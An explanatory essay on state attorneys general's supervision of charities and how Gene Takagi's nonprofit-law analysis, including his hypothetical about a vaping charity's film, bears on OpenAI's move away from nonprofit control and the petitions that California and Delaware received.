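# Gene Takagi on the role of state attorneys general in overseeing OpenAI

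## How attorneys general supervised charities before OpenAI

In the United States, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are mainly responsible for holding charities to their stated purposes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came under this supervision because it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and only later took in investors through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025, it changed its ownership structure under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated. Both offices relied on powers that were much older than OpenAI and that they had previously used mostly on hospitals, health insurers and small charities that mishandled donations.

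Since November 2023, Gene Takagi has been explaining the OpenAI case to people who run nonprofits. He is a principal at NEO Law Group, which advises nonprofits, and publishes its Nonprofit Law Blog. The blog's biography page, *Gene Takagi*, says he has represented more than 800 nonprofits and has spoken at conferences of the state officials who regulate them. BoardSource's *Gene Takagi*, a profile from an organisation that supports nonprofit boards, adds that he taught an advanced course in nonprofit law at Columbia University and that the American Bar Association's nonprofit committee named him Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer in 2016. He has also been a regular guest since 2010 on Tony Martignetti Nonprofit Radio, a podcast for small and mid-sized charities, and was still contributing in January 2026. The listing for its episode on OpenAI, *Lessons From The Sam Altman & OpenAI Headlines*, introduces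 him as "our legal contributor".

### Why the attorney general enforces a charity's duties

The owners of a business can sue managers who cheat them, but a charity has no owners. Its beneficiaries are the public, or some large and changing part of it, and hardly anyone can prove that they were owed a particular benefit.

Trust law had the same gap centuries ago. A charitable trust legally restricts assets to the charitable purpose for which someone gave or raised them. Unlike a private trust, it usually has no named beneficiaries who can take a dishonest trustee to court. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, traces the remedy to the English Crown. The king had a duty to defend subjects who could not defend themselves, including charities, and his attorney general carried out that duty. American attorneys general inherited the role.

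In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that only the attorney general could bring actions to enforce charitable trusts, and it applied that rule to a charitable corporation. Howard Hughes had founded the institute in Delaware in 1953 and made himself its trustee, with full control. He died in 1976 without naming a successor, and an executive committee took over. Delaware's attorney general sued to settle who should run the institute, and the administrator of Hughes's estate joined the suit. The institute challenged only the administrator's right to sue. The court dismissed the administrator, reasoning that if others could sue, trustees would face endless suits from people with no certain stake in the outcome.

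The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2021) gives examples of wrongs that only an attorney general can pursue. A trustee might take money held for poor children's scholarships, or someone might divert a nonprofit hospital's sale proceeds, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

The weakness of this system is that very few others can act if the attorney general does nothing. The charity's directors have the first duty to protect it, and an attorney general may let an outsider, known as a relator, sue in the state's name. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, asked California's attorney general for relator status. OpenAI told the court in his lawsuit that the attorney general had turned him down (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025).

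### California's powers, from registration to court

In California, a charity must register with the attorney general within 30 days of receiving charitable property, according to the office's slides for the California State Senate, and must then file financial reports every year. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, issued under Xavier Becerra, reports some 135,000 registered organisations with assets of about $905 billion. Staff at the registry read the filings, take complaints from the public and pass suspicious cases to a unit of lawyers and auditors.

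That unit can open an investigation without a complaint. It asks the charity for records, interviews directors and employees, and can subpoena documents from third parties. An audit takes six months to a few years, and its findings stay confidential unless the office brings a formal action. The guide's list of concerns includes self-dealing, diverting charitable assets and selling them at an unfair price. Charitable assets are money, property or rights that a nonprofit holds for its stated purpose and may not use for private gain. The office generally stays out of disputes within a board, but it may step in if there is a significant loss of charitable assets.

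Many cases end informally. If one does not, the attorney general can go to court to recover the money with lost income and interest, remove directors, forbid particular acts or dissolve the charity. A charity that loses may also have to pay the state's legal and audit costs.

### Notice and consent

Attorneys general review charities' large transactions before they happen. California law requires a charity only to notify the attorney general of some transactions but to get the office's written agreement for others, a distinction that matters a great deal for OpenAI.

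A charity selling its whole business normally only has to notify the attorney general. Section 5913 of the Corporations Code, which Urban Institute's *Sale of Assets* reproduces, requires 20 days' written notice before a charity disposes of "all or substantially all of its assets". The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the charity's assets, by either book value or fair market value. The office treats related transactions as one, so a charity cannot avoid giving notice by splitting up a deal. To decide whether transactions are related, the office considers, for instance, whether completing the first depends on completing the second. Notice gives the office time and information, and the office may ask for an independent appraisal. An attorney general who objects to the deal cannot veto it and has to persuade the charity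 or sue.

Conversion usually means changing a nonprofit's business into a for-profit one, often by transferring its assets for payment. California's conversion rule is narrower and covers a charity that changes its own corporate form. That charity needs the attorney general's written consent, which is given only on certification that all the charitable assets will go to another charity. A charity that keeps its status and sells its business to a company may need only to give notice, although the commercial result is much the same.

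| Transaction by a California charity | Duty to the attorney general | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of all or substantially all assets | Notice | 20 days in advance |
| Merger with another charity | Notice | 20 days in advance |
| Merger with a for-profit company | Consent | Written, in advance |
| Conversion to a for-profit corporation | Consent | All charitable assets go to another charity |
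| Sale of a health facility to a for-profit buyer | Consent | Public meeting and review of statutory factors |

In California's statutes, "public benefit corporation" means an ordinary charitable corporation, but in Delaware and in writing about OpenAI, the term means a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Below, "public benefit corporation" (PBC) refers only to the for-profit kind.

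Health facilities get the closest review. Under the California Corporations Code's *Health Facilities* article, which dates from 1996, a nonprofit that runs a hospital or similar facility needs the attorney general's consent before it sells a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer or hands over control of them. A change in voting control of its governing body also counts as a transfer. The attorney general must hold at least one public meeting and has 90 days to decide, which can be extended by 45. The office can refuse or consent, with or without conditions.

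The statute gives a non-exhaustive list of factors for that decision. They include whether the terms are fair and reasonable to the nonprofit, whether any private person will profit improperly, and whether the deal involves a breach of trust. The attorney general also considers whether the proceeds will be used consistently with the charitable trust on which the nonprofit held the assets. Another factor is whether the deal is at fair market value. This means the most likely price in a competitive and open market, where buyer and seller both act prudently and with knowledge and the asset has been on offer for a reasonable time. A separate factor is whether the parties have manipulated that value downwards.

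Since 2018, this article has also expressly entitled the attorney general to ask a court to order performance of any condition and to recover the cost of enforcing it. None of this binds OpenAI, because it runs no hospital, but the factors are still a good list of what a regulator would want to know whenever charitable assets pass to investors.

### Delaware, and why OpenAI answers to two states

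Delaware's law sets out much less procedure. Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no general rule requiring a charity to notify the attorney general before selling its assets. The office has the old common-law power to protect charitable assets, the kind used in the Hughes case. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

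Delaware had no notice rule, and its review of OpenAI began with press reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), Attorney General Kathleen Jennings responded to those reports by writing to OpenAI that her office should see the terms of any deal before it closed. Such a letter carries the threat of a lawsuit. The attorney general also has a more drastic remedy under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*. She can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter, and the court can then wind up the corporation's affairs.

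Delaware, like California, is stricter about health care. The Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* requires 180 days' notice and covers, among other transactions, joint ventures, which are businesses that a nonprofit owns with private investors. The attorney general initially determines how much of the converting body's fair market value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery must approve the figure. That sum goes to a new foundation, whose board may not include former directors or managers of the old nonprofit. In 2026 Delaware barred for-profit takeovers of nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028.

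Both states have jurisdiction over OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. In *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control*, law professors Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) write that the state of incorporation regulates a conversion, as does any other state where the nonprofit has significant operations. They note that most of OpenAI's assets are also in California.

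According to California's guide, the state's notice and consent rules for transactions bind corporations "formed in California", which OpenAI was not. The health facilities article, by contrast, expressly covers nonprofits from other states. California's strongest basis for overseeing OpenAI is therefore its general supervisory power, which according to the California Department of Justice extends to any person or entity that solicits or holds charitable assets. How much that power allows was in dispute. The petitioners who wanted California to act argued that the internal affairs doctrine, which leaves a corporation's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed, did not apply. In a letter to the attorney general, OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability", which suggests that it did not agree.

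### Enforcement as Takagi's blog reported it

Statutes give little idea of how often an office uses them. The blog's notes on a July 2017 talk by Elizabeth Kim, a supervising deputy attorney general in California, are more useful for that. Kim described escalating measures, from an informal contact or an audit letter, through subpoenas and corrective letters, to civil suits and criminal charges. One intermediate measure is a written promise to comply, which the office files with a court so that breaking it is contempt.

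The Nonprofit Law Blog also recorded Kim's figures. Since new regulations took effect in January 2016, the office had suspended 200 registrations, revoked 300 and issued 20 cease and desist orders. Another 62,000 organisations were delinquent, and 137,000 had never registered. The registry had just over 50 staff. Given those numbers, most charities that neglected their filings could expect not to hear from the office for a long time.

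When those regulations were in draft, Takagi, Bradrick and Rosen (2014) warned the attorney general that a charity could automatically lose its registration for leaving part of a single form blank. They conceded that the office might never use the power that way but still thought it unreasonable. Bradrick (2015), Takagi's colleague at NEO Law Group, reported in *California's New Regulations* that the final version made directors personally liable in some circumstances and allowed the office to force a transfer of assets. Takagi writes as an adviser to charities and has not welcomed every extension of the attorney general's power.

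He had no such objection to the office's action against ZeroDivide, a San Francisco nonprofit that brought technology to low-income communities. ZeroDivide acted as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project without its own charitable status. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Stipulated Judgment Against ZeroDivide for Misspending Donations* (2022) set out the allegations. Between 2014 and 2016, six funders, including the Ford Foundation and the California Endowment, gave money for two named programmes. As ZeroDivide's other income shrank, it spent about $606,000 of those restricted donations on other programmes and on staff who worked elsewhere, and the board knew but did not stop it.

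The parties settled at once, subject to a court's approval. ZeroDivide and its directors and officers agreed to pay $326,008 in damages and $138,525 in penalties, fees and costs. The directors had to dissolve the organisation, and two officers accepted a three-year ban from leading charities in California. The damages went to Community Initiatives, the new sponsor of one of the programmes. Takagi had once served on that charity's board.

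Two days after the announcement, Nonprofit Law Blog published *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations*. Linda J. Rosenthal, a lawyer writing on LexBlog, names Takagi as its author. Much of the post is the attorney general's press release. Takagi added a short introduction and ten lessons, including to follow the terms of a charitable trust, to avoid "borrowing" from a restricted fund to pay general costs, and to make sure directors understand their duties towards each fund separately. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the warning against borrowing applied "even if the intent is to replenish and repay" the fund. In slides for an audience of fiscal sponsors, *Fiscal Sponsorship* (Takagi, 2025), he posed a harder question, marked as advanced, about a loan from a project's fund to the general fund at a market rate of interest.

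ZeroDivide is a small case with clear facts, since the donors were named, the restrictions were in writing and the money could be traced. It shows that directors can have to pay personally for letting charitable money go to another use. The case does not help with valuing a charity's share of a business, so California had to look to its health insurers for guidance on that.

### Blue Cross of California

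In 1993, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold a minority of the shares to the public. The parent stayed a nonprofit. When the group later sought to become fully for-profit, the state required its charitable value to stay with charity. In 1996 that value went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Horwitz and colleagues put the total at $3.2 billion.

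They also write that California's attorney general "oversaw" the payments, but the credit probably belongs at least partly to the state's Department of Corporations. The department then licensed health plans in California, and Blue Cross needed its approval to restructure. The attorney general had a say as supervisor of charitable assets. But the office's consent power over health facilities became law only in 1996 and covers bodies that provide care, so it would not have given the office a veto over an insurer. Most likely, the department set the terms and the attorney general had a lesser part.

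Critics later argued that the price was too low. Horwitz and colleagues note that investors in converted insurers and hospitals made even larger gains soon afterwards, which suggests that the appraisals had undervalued what the public gave up. The form of payment matters as much as the appraisal, because a foundation that takes cash misses any later rise in value, while one that takes shares benefits from a rise but risks a loss.

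Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, told California's attorney general that Blue Cross was perhaps the key precedent for OpenAI. In both cases, a nonprofit parent had a for-profit subsidiary with outside investors, and the public had a claim to the value of a whole business, which far exceeded what donors had given.

The health foundations had boards separate from the companies that had produced their money, but OpenAI's nonprofit kept its tie to the company, and nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation drew a principle from the health conversions, that charitable assets belong to the public and need independent governance.

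Purpose is a harder problem. An insurer's charitable aim is health, which a foundation can pursue with grants long after the insurer has gone. OpenAI's declared aim is for one particular technology to benefit everyone, and if the nonprofit sold its control of the company building that technology, it might not be able to buy back the same influence at any price. But OpenAI's certificate of incorporation weakens this argument, because it gives the purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology, which a grant-making foundation could do.

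Control also makes the price harder to set. Horwitz and colleagues report that investment bankers typically value control at 20% to 40% of a company's worth, and OpenAI was then valued at $157 billion. The price would also have to include the nonprofit's right to profits beyond the investors' cap, which could be as high as 100 times their investment. The professors thought this right might be the hardest part to estimate, since only ten companies in the previous decade had made more than 100 times the money invested in them.

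## Takagi's 2023 analysis of a charity inside a business

In November 2023, a charity's board controlled OpenAI's business. When OpenAI created the for-profit company, it capped the returns that investors and employees could earn, with anything above the cap belonging to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The company's first duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023). Altman returned to the job before the end of the month, and he and the new chair, Bret Taylor, announced a new initial board made up of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo (Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has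 a new initial board*).

Five days after the dismissal, Takagi (2023) turned the dispute into a hypothetical about a film in *An OpenAI-Inspired Nonprofit Law Story*. In it, a charity that educates people about the dangers of vaping accepts $2 million from someone whose child has recently died of throat cancer, on the condition that it use the money to make a film on the subject. The charity hires a filmmaker and they produce a documentary, but they still need money to market and distribute it. The charity therefore creates a for-profit subsidiary, puts the film into it at a value of $2 million, and sells equity to a few wealthy investors for $8 million, which makes the subsidiary a joint venture.

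Some of the investors then persuade the filmmaker and the charity's founder to make a different film, a romance between the head of an e-cigarette company and an anti-vaping advocate, with a hero who looks good while vaping. The investors would accept an anti-vaping message in the end credits. They have well-known actors ready for cameos and another $10 million, which cuts the charity's share of the total investment from 20% to 10%. The other directors are split, and the investors are threatening them. The Nonprofit Law Blog's first instalment ends before the board decides.

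### Why the restriction follows the film

Takagi first asks who owns the film. If the charity still owned it, the directors would have to use it for the charity's mission. The articles and bylaws are the main evidence of that mission, but tax filings, the website and fundraising appeals also count. However, the joint venture owns the film, and the owners of a for-profit company can often change its aims freely. An ordinary film company, for example, could drop the documentary and shoot the romance.

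This joint venture cannot, because the film is subject to a charitable trust. The charity made it with charitable money, and moving it into a company does not lift the restriction. In the second part on the Nonprofit Law Blog, Takagi allows one exception, if the company paid fair market value for what it received, but he says it did not.

An investor might object that the charity received shares in return for the film. Takagi does not address this objection, but his later remarks on valuation suggest a reply. The film went into the venture at $2 million, which was what it had cost to make, but its market value may have been much higher.

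Part Two refers readers to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*, which describes a broader California rule. Even if the donor set no conditions, a gift is tied to the purposes the charity had declared when it accepted the gift. It remains tied to them if the charity later amends its purposes, transfers the assets or dissolves. The rule may also cover income the charity earns, on the theory that donations paid for the base that produced it. If the original purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, the assets must go to a purpose as close to it as possible, under a rule known as cy pres.

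Not all legal scholars welcome the doctrine. The same explainer links to a 2005 article in which Robert Katz argued that trust law should not limit a board's discretion over a charity's mission and unrestricted assets. His argument would not help the vaping charity's board much, because the donor expressly restricted the $2 million. It could matter more for a charity whose donors gave without conditions.

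### Protecting the film inside the venture

Takagi expects the charity to have protected the film before any investor bought in, by writing limits into the venture's governing documents and making itself the venture's manager. In the story, it did both. The documents require the charity's participation to further its charitable purpose. They also require the venture to let the charity act exclusively for that purpose, with only incidental benefit to the investors, and they forbid running the venture primarily to enrich its owners. The investors saw all this before they paid. Takagi notes that the law does not require every one of these provisions. He adds that, because a company's owners may be able to amend its documents, the charity should also have made sure that no amendment could pass without its approval.

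The control a charity needs in a joint venture depends on how much of its assets it contributes, according to *Nonprofit Joint Ventures*, a Nonprofit Law Blog explainer that Takagi also recommended. A charity that contributes all its assets should control a majority of the venture's governing body. Half may be enough if it has extra protections, such as the power to choose and dismiss the chief executive or a clause that puts the charitable purpose ahead of profit. A charity that contributes only some of its assets must control the venture's charitable activities but can leave the others to the investors. A charity without the necessary control risks its tax exemption as well as its assets.

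When the charity's directors manage the venture, they have fiduciary duties to both the charity and the venture's governing body. They must act in the charity's interests, which includes protecting the assets it transferred. They must also advance the purposes in the venture's own documents. Both duties are easier to fulfill if those purposes match the charity's exactly. But if the venture's purposes also include reaching the biggest possible audience for the film, the directors may be unable to fulfill both.

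### The board's three options

The board could tell the investors that the venture will make the documentary, even if that rules out a commercial film using the same footage. This option best fits the restriction on the film. But the charity could lose the support of the filmmaker and the other owners, and Takagi warns that this might damage its ability to pursue its mission even if the documentary comes out.

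OpenAI's directors had just faced a similar consequence for using their authority. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) recall in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that almost all of the company's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. They point out that the employees had a financial interest in the company, which was reportedly valued at $80 billion to $90 billion, and that their protest letter might have meant more without that interest.

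Alternatively, the charity could sell its stake at fair market value. Takagi says any sale would have to be negotiated fairly and at arm's length, which he expects to be difficult because the venture's shares aren't publicly traded. Besides a fixed payment, the charity might ask for a share of the film's later earnings, a mission-related message in the end credits, and rights to some footage for a documentary to be released after the commercial film. In return, it would presumably give up its role as manager, and the investors could make the film as a romance.

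Under Takagi's remaining option, the charity would resign as manager but remain an owner. It would then have to keep appropriate restrictions on the film or receive fair market value for it. The deal might include a separate documentary, the right to edit everything the commercial film conveys about e-cigarettes, and an anti-vaping campaign. The charity could still share in the profits. Takagi does not describe the drawback, but the charity would presumably have to rely on its contract instead of giving instructions as manager.

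The donor's condition still applies whichever option the board chooses. Takagi reasons that the restriction on the $2 million became a restriction on the film, and that if the charity sells the film, it must spend the proceeds on another documentary on the same topic. The board may therefore sell the film, provided it gets a proper price and spends the money as the donor intended.

### What the film is worth

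Takagi argues that the film's market value depends on what its owner is allowed to do with it, but the only value he gives is the $2 million spent on it. The example below takes that figure and the charity's 10% share from his story. All other figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose a buyer who could use the film only as a documentary would pay $500,000, while a buyer free to turn it into a commercial romance would pay $30 million. The investors might offer $2 million and argue that this repaid everything the charity had spent. Or they might offer $500,000, arguing that the film is restricted. But if they then made the romance, they would have paid the restricted price for an unrestricted asset, and the charity would have lost $29.5 million in value to private owners. By Takagi's reasoning, the price has to reflect whatever restrictions apply, so $500,000 would be fair only if the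 film remained a documentary after the sale.

The charity's small share complicates this. Leaving the venture's cash aside, 10% of a $30 million film is $3 million, and the investors could say that this is all the charity owns. The charity could answer that they cannot make the romance until it agrees to give up control of the film, so it is selling the whole $29.5 million difference. The investors might reply that their actors and contacts account for much of that difference. Takagi does not discuss this argument and leaves the price to negotiation, but negotiations seem most likely to stall over it. The same distinction between the price of a share and the price of giving up control later came up when OpenAI planned to leave its nonprofit's control.

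He also leaves open how the charity could spend a large surplus. If it received $30 million for a film that cost $2 million, the donor's condition might restrict all the money to documentaries about vaping, or the charity might be free to spend some of it on the rest of its mission.

### From the film to OpenAI

In December 2023, Takagi discussed OpenAI on episode 670 of Nonprofit Radio. In *Nonprofit Radio*, his Nonprofit Law Blog post about the conversation, he presented it as a source of lessons for "nonprofit collaborations heavily influenced by money". He noted that most stories about Altman's dismissal did not discuss the nonprofit laws that may have shaped OpenAI's structure and some of the decisions. He suspected that OpenAI's for-profit company was a nonprofit joint venture, which he defined as an entity in which a charity holds an equity stake to further its mission and not just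 as a prudent investment.

The classification matters because a charity can sell an ordinary investment whenever the price is good, but a stake that is part of its mission is subject to the limits on purpose, private benefit and control. Takagi said he could not be certain without the company's operating agreement, which was private.

Later evidence supports his suspicion. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quoted a clause of the operating agreement under which the company's duties to the nonprofit's mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The blog's explainer recommends almost exactly the same protection for joint ventures. Horwitz also discussed OpenAI in terms of a joint venture, according to Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *Changing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could have big consequences*.

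The film story closely resembles how OpenAI's charity came to share its work with investors. OpenAI's board also decided that gifts and grants were too small for its purpose and brought in private money. Its investors, like those in the story, knew the terms. OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees began with large purple boxes, and everyone signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their whole stake. Aprill and colleagues quote a further warning to investors in one of the companies that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

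The causes of the two conflicts are less similar. In the film story, the investors want a different product, and any director can see that it no longer serves the mission. OpenAI's board complained that Altman lacked candour. Aprill and colleagues think the directors seemed worried that they were losing the ability to supervise him, and therefore could not tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. If that was the reason, they write, the directors were acting responsibly. But a judgement about a chief executive's honesty is much harder to defend in public than a refusal to glamorise vaping.

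OpenAI also had a safeguard that Takagi left out of his story. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The film investors' profits are also uncapped, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to everything above its investors' profit caps. That arrangement ended in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Until then, a percentage like the film charity's 10% would therefore have been a poor measure of what the nonprofit owned.

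Tracing the charitable assets would also be harder at OpenAI. The film is one asset made with one gift, whereas OpenAI's technology grew out of years of research, much of it done after investors arrived. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the new company was continuing "the development roadmap started at OpenAI Nonprofit", which is some evidence of a link to the charity's money. Takagi's story gives little help in deciding how far a charitable trust extends into technology that a company later built on the charity's work using private capital.

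### Control that money may not replace

The film story fits OpenAI least well on safety. A vaping charity that sells at a good price can make another documentary, perhaps a better one, and the investors' romance film does limited harm. OpenAI's nonprofit was meant to influence how a powerful technology is built and used. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "the true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity", whether or not OpenAI builds it.

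Some of the means to that end require control. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritise. A foundation that had sold its control could not order such a merger, however rich it was. The board also had the power to determine when the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The film story has no equivalent to that power. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Chan Loui discussed why control of OpenAI might be "priceless" to the nonprofit's mission.

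Takagi's analysis leaves some room for this concern. Two of his options let the charity receive influence over the film as part of its compensation, through messages in the credits or editing rights. By analogy, OpenAI's nonprofit could ask for binding safety conditions in addition to money. Compliance with those conditions would be harder to check than whether a finished film contains an agreed message, which is fairly easy. The conditions would have to cover systems that do not yet exist, and somebody would have to keep checking that the company obeyed them.

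Takagi does not say who that should be, or who would step in if the vaping charity's directors sold the film too cheaply. Part Two addresses the board's duties, but neither it, Part One, nor his post about the podcast mentions attorneys general. For California, the explainer on charitable trusts that he listed as further reading quotes the statute giving the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising them. That an attorney general could hold the directors to the duties Takagi describes is an inference, though a modest one.

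Aprill and colleagues wrote that if OpenAI's board dissolved the charity or changed its purposes, it would typically have to notify regulators, and the charity's existing assets would have to remain devoted to charity. But they doubted that state and federal regulators with depleted budgets could intervene effectively against strong incentives to profit.

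## The plan to end nonprofit control and the petitions against it, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, when OpenAI was reportedly planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, a short note on Takagi's blog described "the critical issue" as whether the charity had received fair market value when it transferred assets to the for-profit joint venture. The note appeared in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (2024), which has no byline. The blog credits a later list in the same series to Takagi, so he probably wrote the note and made the comment to Yahoo Finance that it repeats.

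Takagi's question was about the past, and by the reasoning of his film story, the answer would determine whether the technology was still subject to a charitable trust. He wrote that outsiders did not know which intellectual property the charity had transferred, when, or whether its value had soared before or after the transfer. He therefore thought it difficult "to presume much at this point".

Whether the price was fair could depend on when it was set. OpenAI created the company in 2019, released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. A price that looks tiny today might have been fair in 2019, when nobody knew whether the research would make money. But the company took over a research programme that was already under way, and an informed buyer might have paid a lot for it.

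Takagi did not discuss the attorneys general in the note. The attorneys general and the petitioners were mostly concerned with a different exchange, in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company.

### Shares in exchange for control

Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, promised in October 2024 that any restructuring would give the nonprofit "full value for its current stake" in the company, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit company would become a PBC with ordinary shares and run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. The nonprofit would receive a minority of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

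OpenAI explained the plan by saying, "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to provide the money, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had already attracted an estimated $20 billion or more, even with capped profits.

In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank, twice the size of its previous round, but it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full amount. Fortune also reported that the plan needed the approval of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. That is formally doubtful, since OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but the deadline gave him much of the power he lacked under the statute. Even a weak lawsuit from him might have delayed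 the restructuring into 2026 and cost OpenAI billions.

News reports usually called the plan a conversion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* rejects that word, arguing that a charity can never become anything else. It can only sell assets to a business, and the same charitable restriction then applies to the proceeds. On this view, OpenAI's nonprofit would be selling its control, and the shares it received would have to be worth at least as much as that control.

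### California's inquiry and Musk's request for an auction

Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, three weeks before the company published its plan. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025), the office described the letter as part of an ongoing investigation. The office asked how OpenAI intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. Takagi had said that outsiders could not answer similar questions, but the office could subpoena the records.

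In January 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both attorneys general for competitive bidding on OpenAI's charitable assets, so that the market would set their value. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that OpenAI dismissed the request as "lawfare" and stood by its plan for an independent valuation.

Toberoff's argument for an auction was reasonable. An appraiser has to guess what a rival would pay for control of OpenAI, whereas an auction would produce actual offers. California's definition of fair market value for hospital sales, which does not bind OpenAI, also assumes that the asset has been offered in an open market. However, a charity cannot simply take the highest bid if the bidder would use the asset against the charity's purpose. Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and could gain from an auction even if he lost, because it would delay OpenAI's fundraising.

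### What the petitioners wanted

Three groups of petitioners pressed the attorneys general to act. They agreed that OpenAI was failing its charitable purpose but wanted different remedies.

Public Citizen began petitioning in January 2024, long before OpenAI announced a plan. It argued that the company had already taken over the nonprofit that was supposed to control it. Its main evidence was Altman's return in November 2023. If the directors could not dismiss a chief executive without losing nearly all the staff, their legal authority might mean little in practice. Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI's organisations had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

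Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate and, if he agreed, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. It cited two grounds in California's Corporations Code, persistent mismanagement and failure to carry out the nonprofit's purposes. The nonprofit's assets would then have to go to other charitable uses. Alternatively, the nonprofit could become truly independent of the company, which would have to pay it a premium for control.

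Dissolution was unlikely. A state can generally dissolve only corporations it created, so the case would probably have belonged in Delaware. Dissolution would also have been a strange way to protect the mission, because another charity would have received the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. Unless that charity also received the power to choose the company's directors, nobody with a charitable duty would have been in charge of the technology.

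A coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaker, was more concerned with who would look after the money. It first wrote to Bonta in January 2025. In April, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets "be diverted for private profit". The petitioners, who included nonprofits, labour leaders and other foundations, asked for the assets to be independently valued and to be governed by people independent of the company.

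This petition is the closest to Takagi's account of charitable trusts because it is about what happened to assets that the charity had to protect. It also addresses a conflict of interest, which his story leaves out. The vaping charity's directors have only the investors to contend with, so an arm's-length negotiation is at least possible. At OpenAI, the chief executive sat on the nonprofit's board while running the company that wanted to leave its control. A fair valuation would not help much if the people accepting it for the charity also answered to the buyer.

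Not For Private Gain argued that money was the wrong remedy. In April 2025, more than 30 people sent the attorneys general a 25-page letter asking both offices to stop the transfer and keep the nonprofit in control. The signatories included Nobel laureates, legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, according to *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI’s nonprofit structure change* (Jones, 2025).

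The petitioners' argument began with the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that "building AGI is not its mission". If that is right, neither a stronger company nor a richer foundation is automatically good for the charity. The directors would have to explain how giving up control made a good outcome for humanity more likely. The purpose in the articles helps the petitioners more than the one in the original certificate, which named research funding, because a foundation can do little to ensure anything about a technology that somebody else controls.

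Rose Chan Loui had made a similar point when she told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit, once outside the company, would be more like a typical corporate foundation. She said that what it would lose was "not a numerical amount".

In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz took a stricter view of the law. They wrote that a charity may abandon the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI's were not extraordinary. They also insisted that any remaining nonprofit receive fair market value, be independent of OpenAI and keep the original purpose. A foundation with a broad programme in health care and education would therefore have failed their test even if the price had been generous.

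The strongest objection to Not For Private Gain is that even complete control of OpenAI would be of little use to the nonprofit if the company could not raise enough capital to stay near the front of the field, because OpenAI would then have little effect on how AGI turned out. In that case, the directors might reasonably prefer a large endowment. The objection depends on investors refusing to fund a company under nonprofit control, which the petitioners had good reason to doubt because OpenAI had already raised so much under it.

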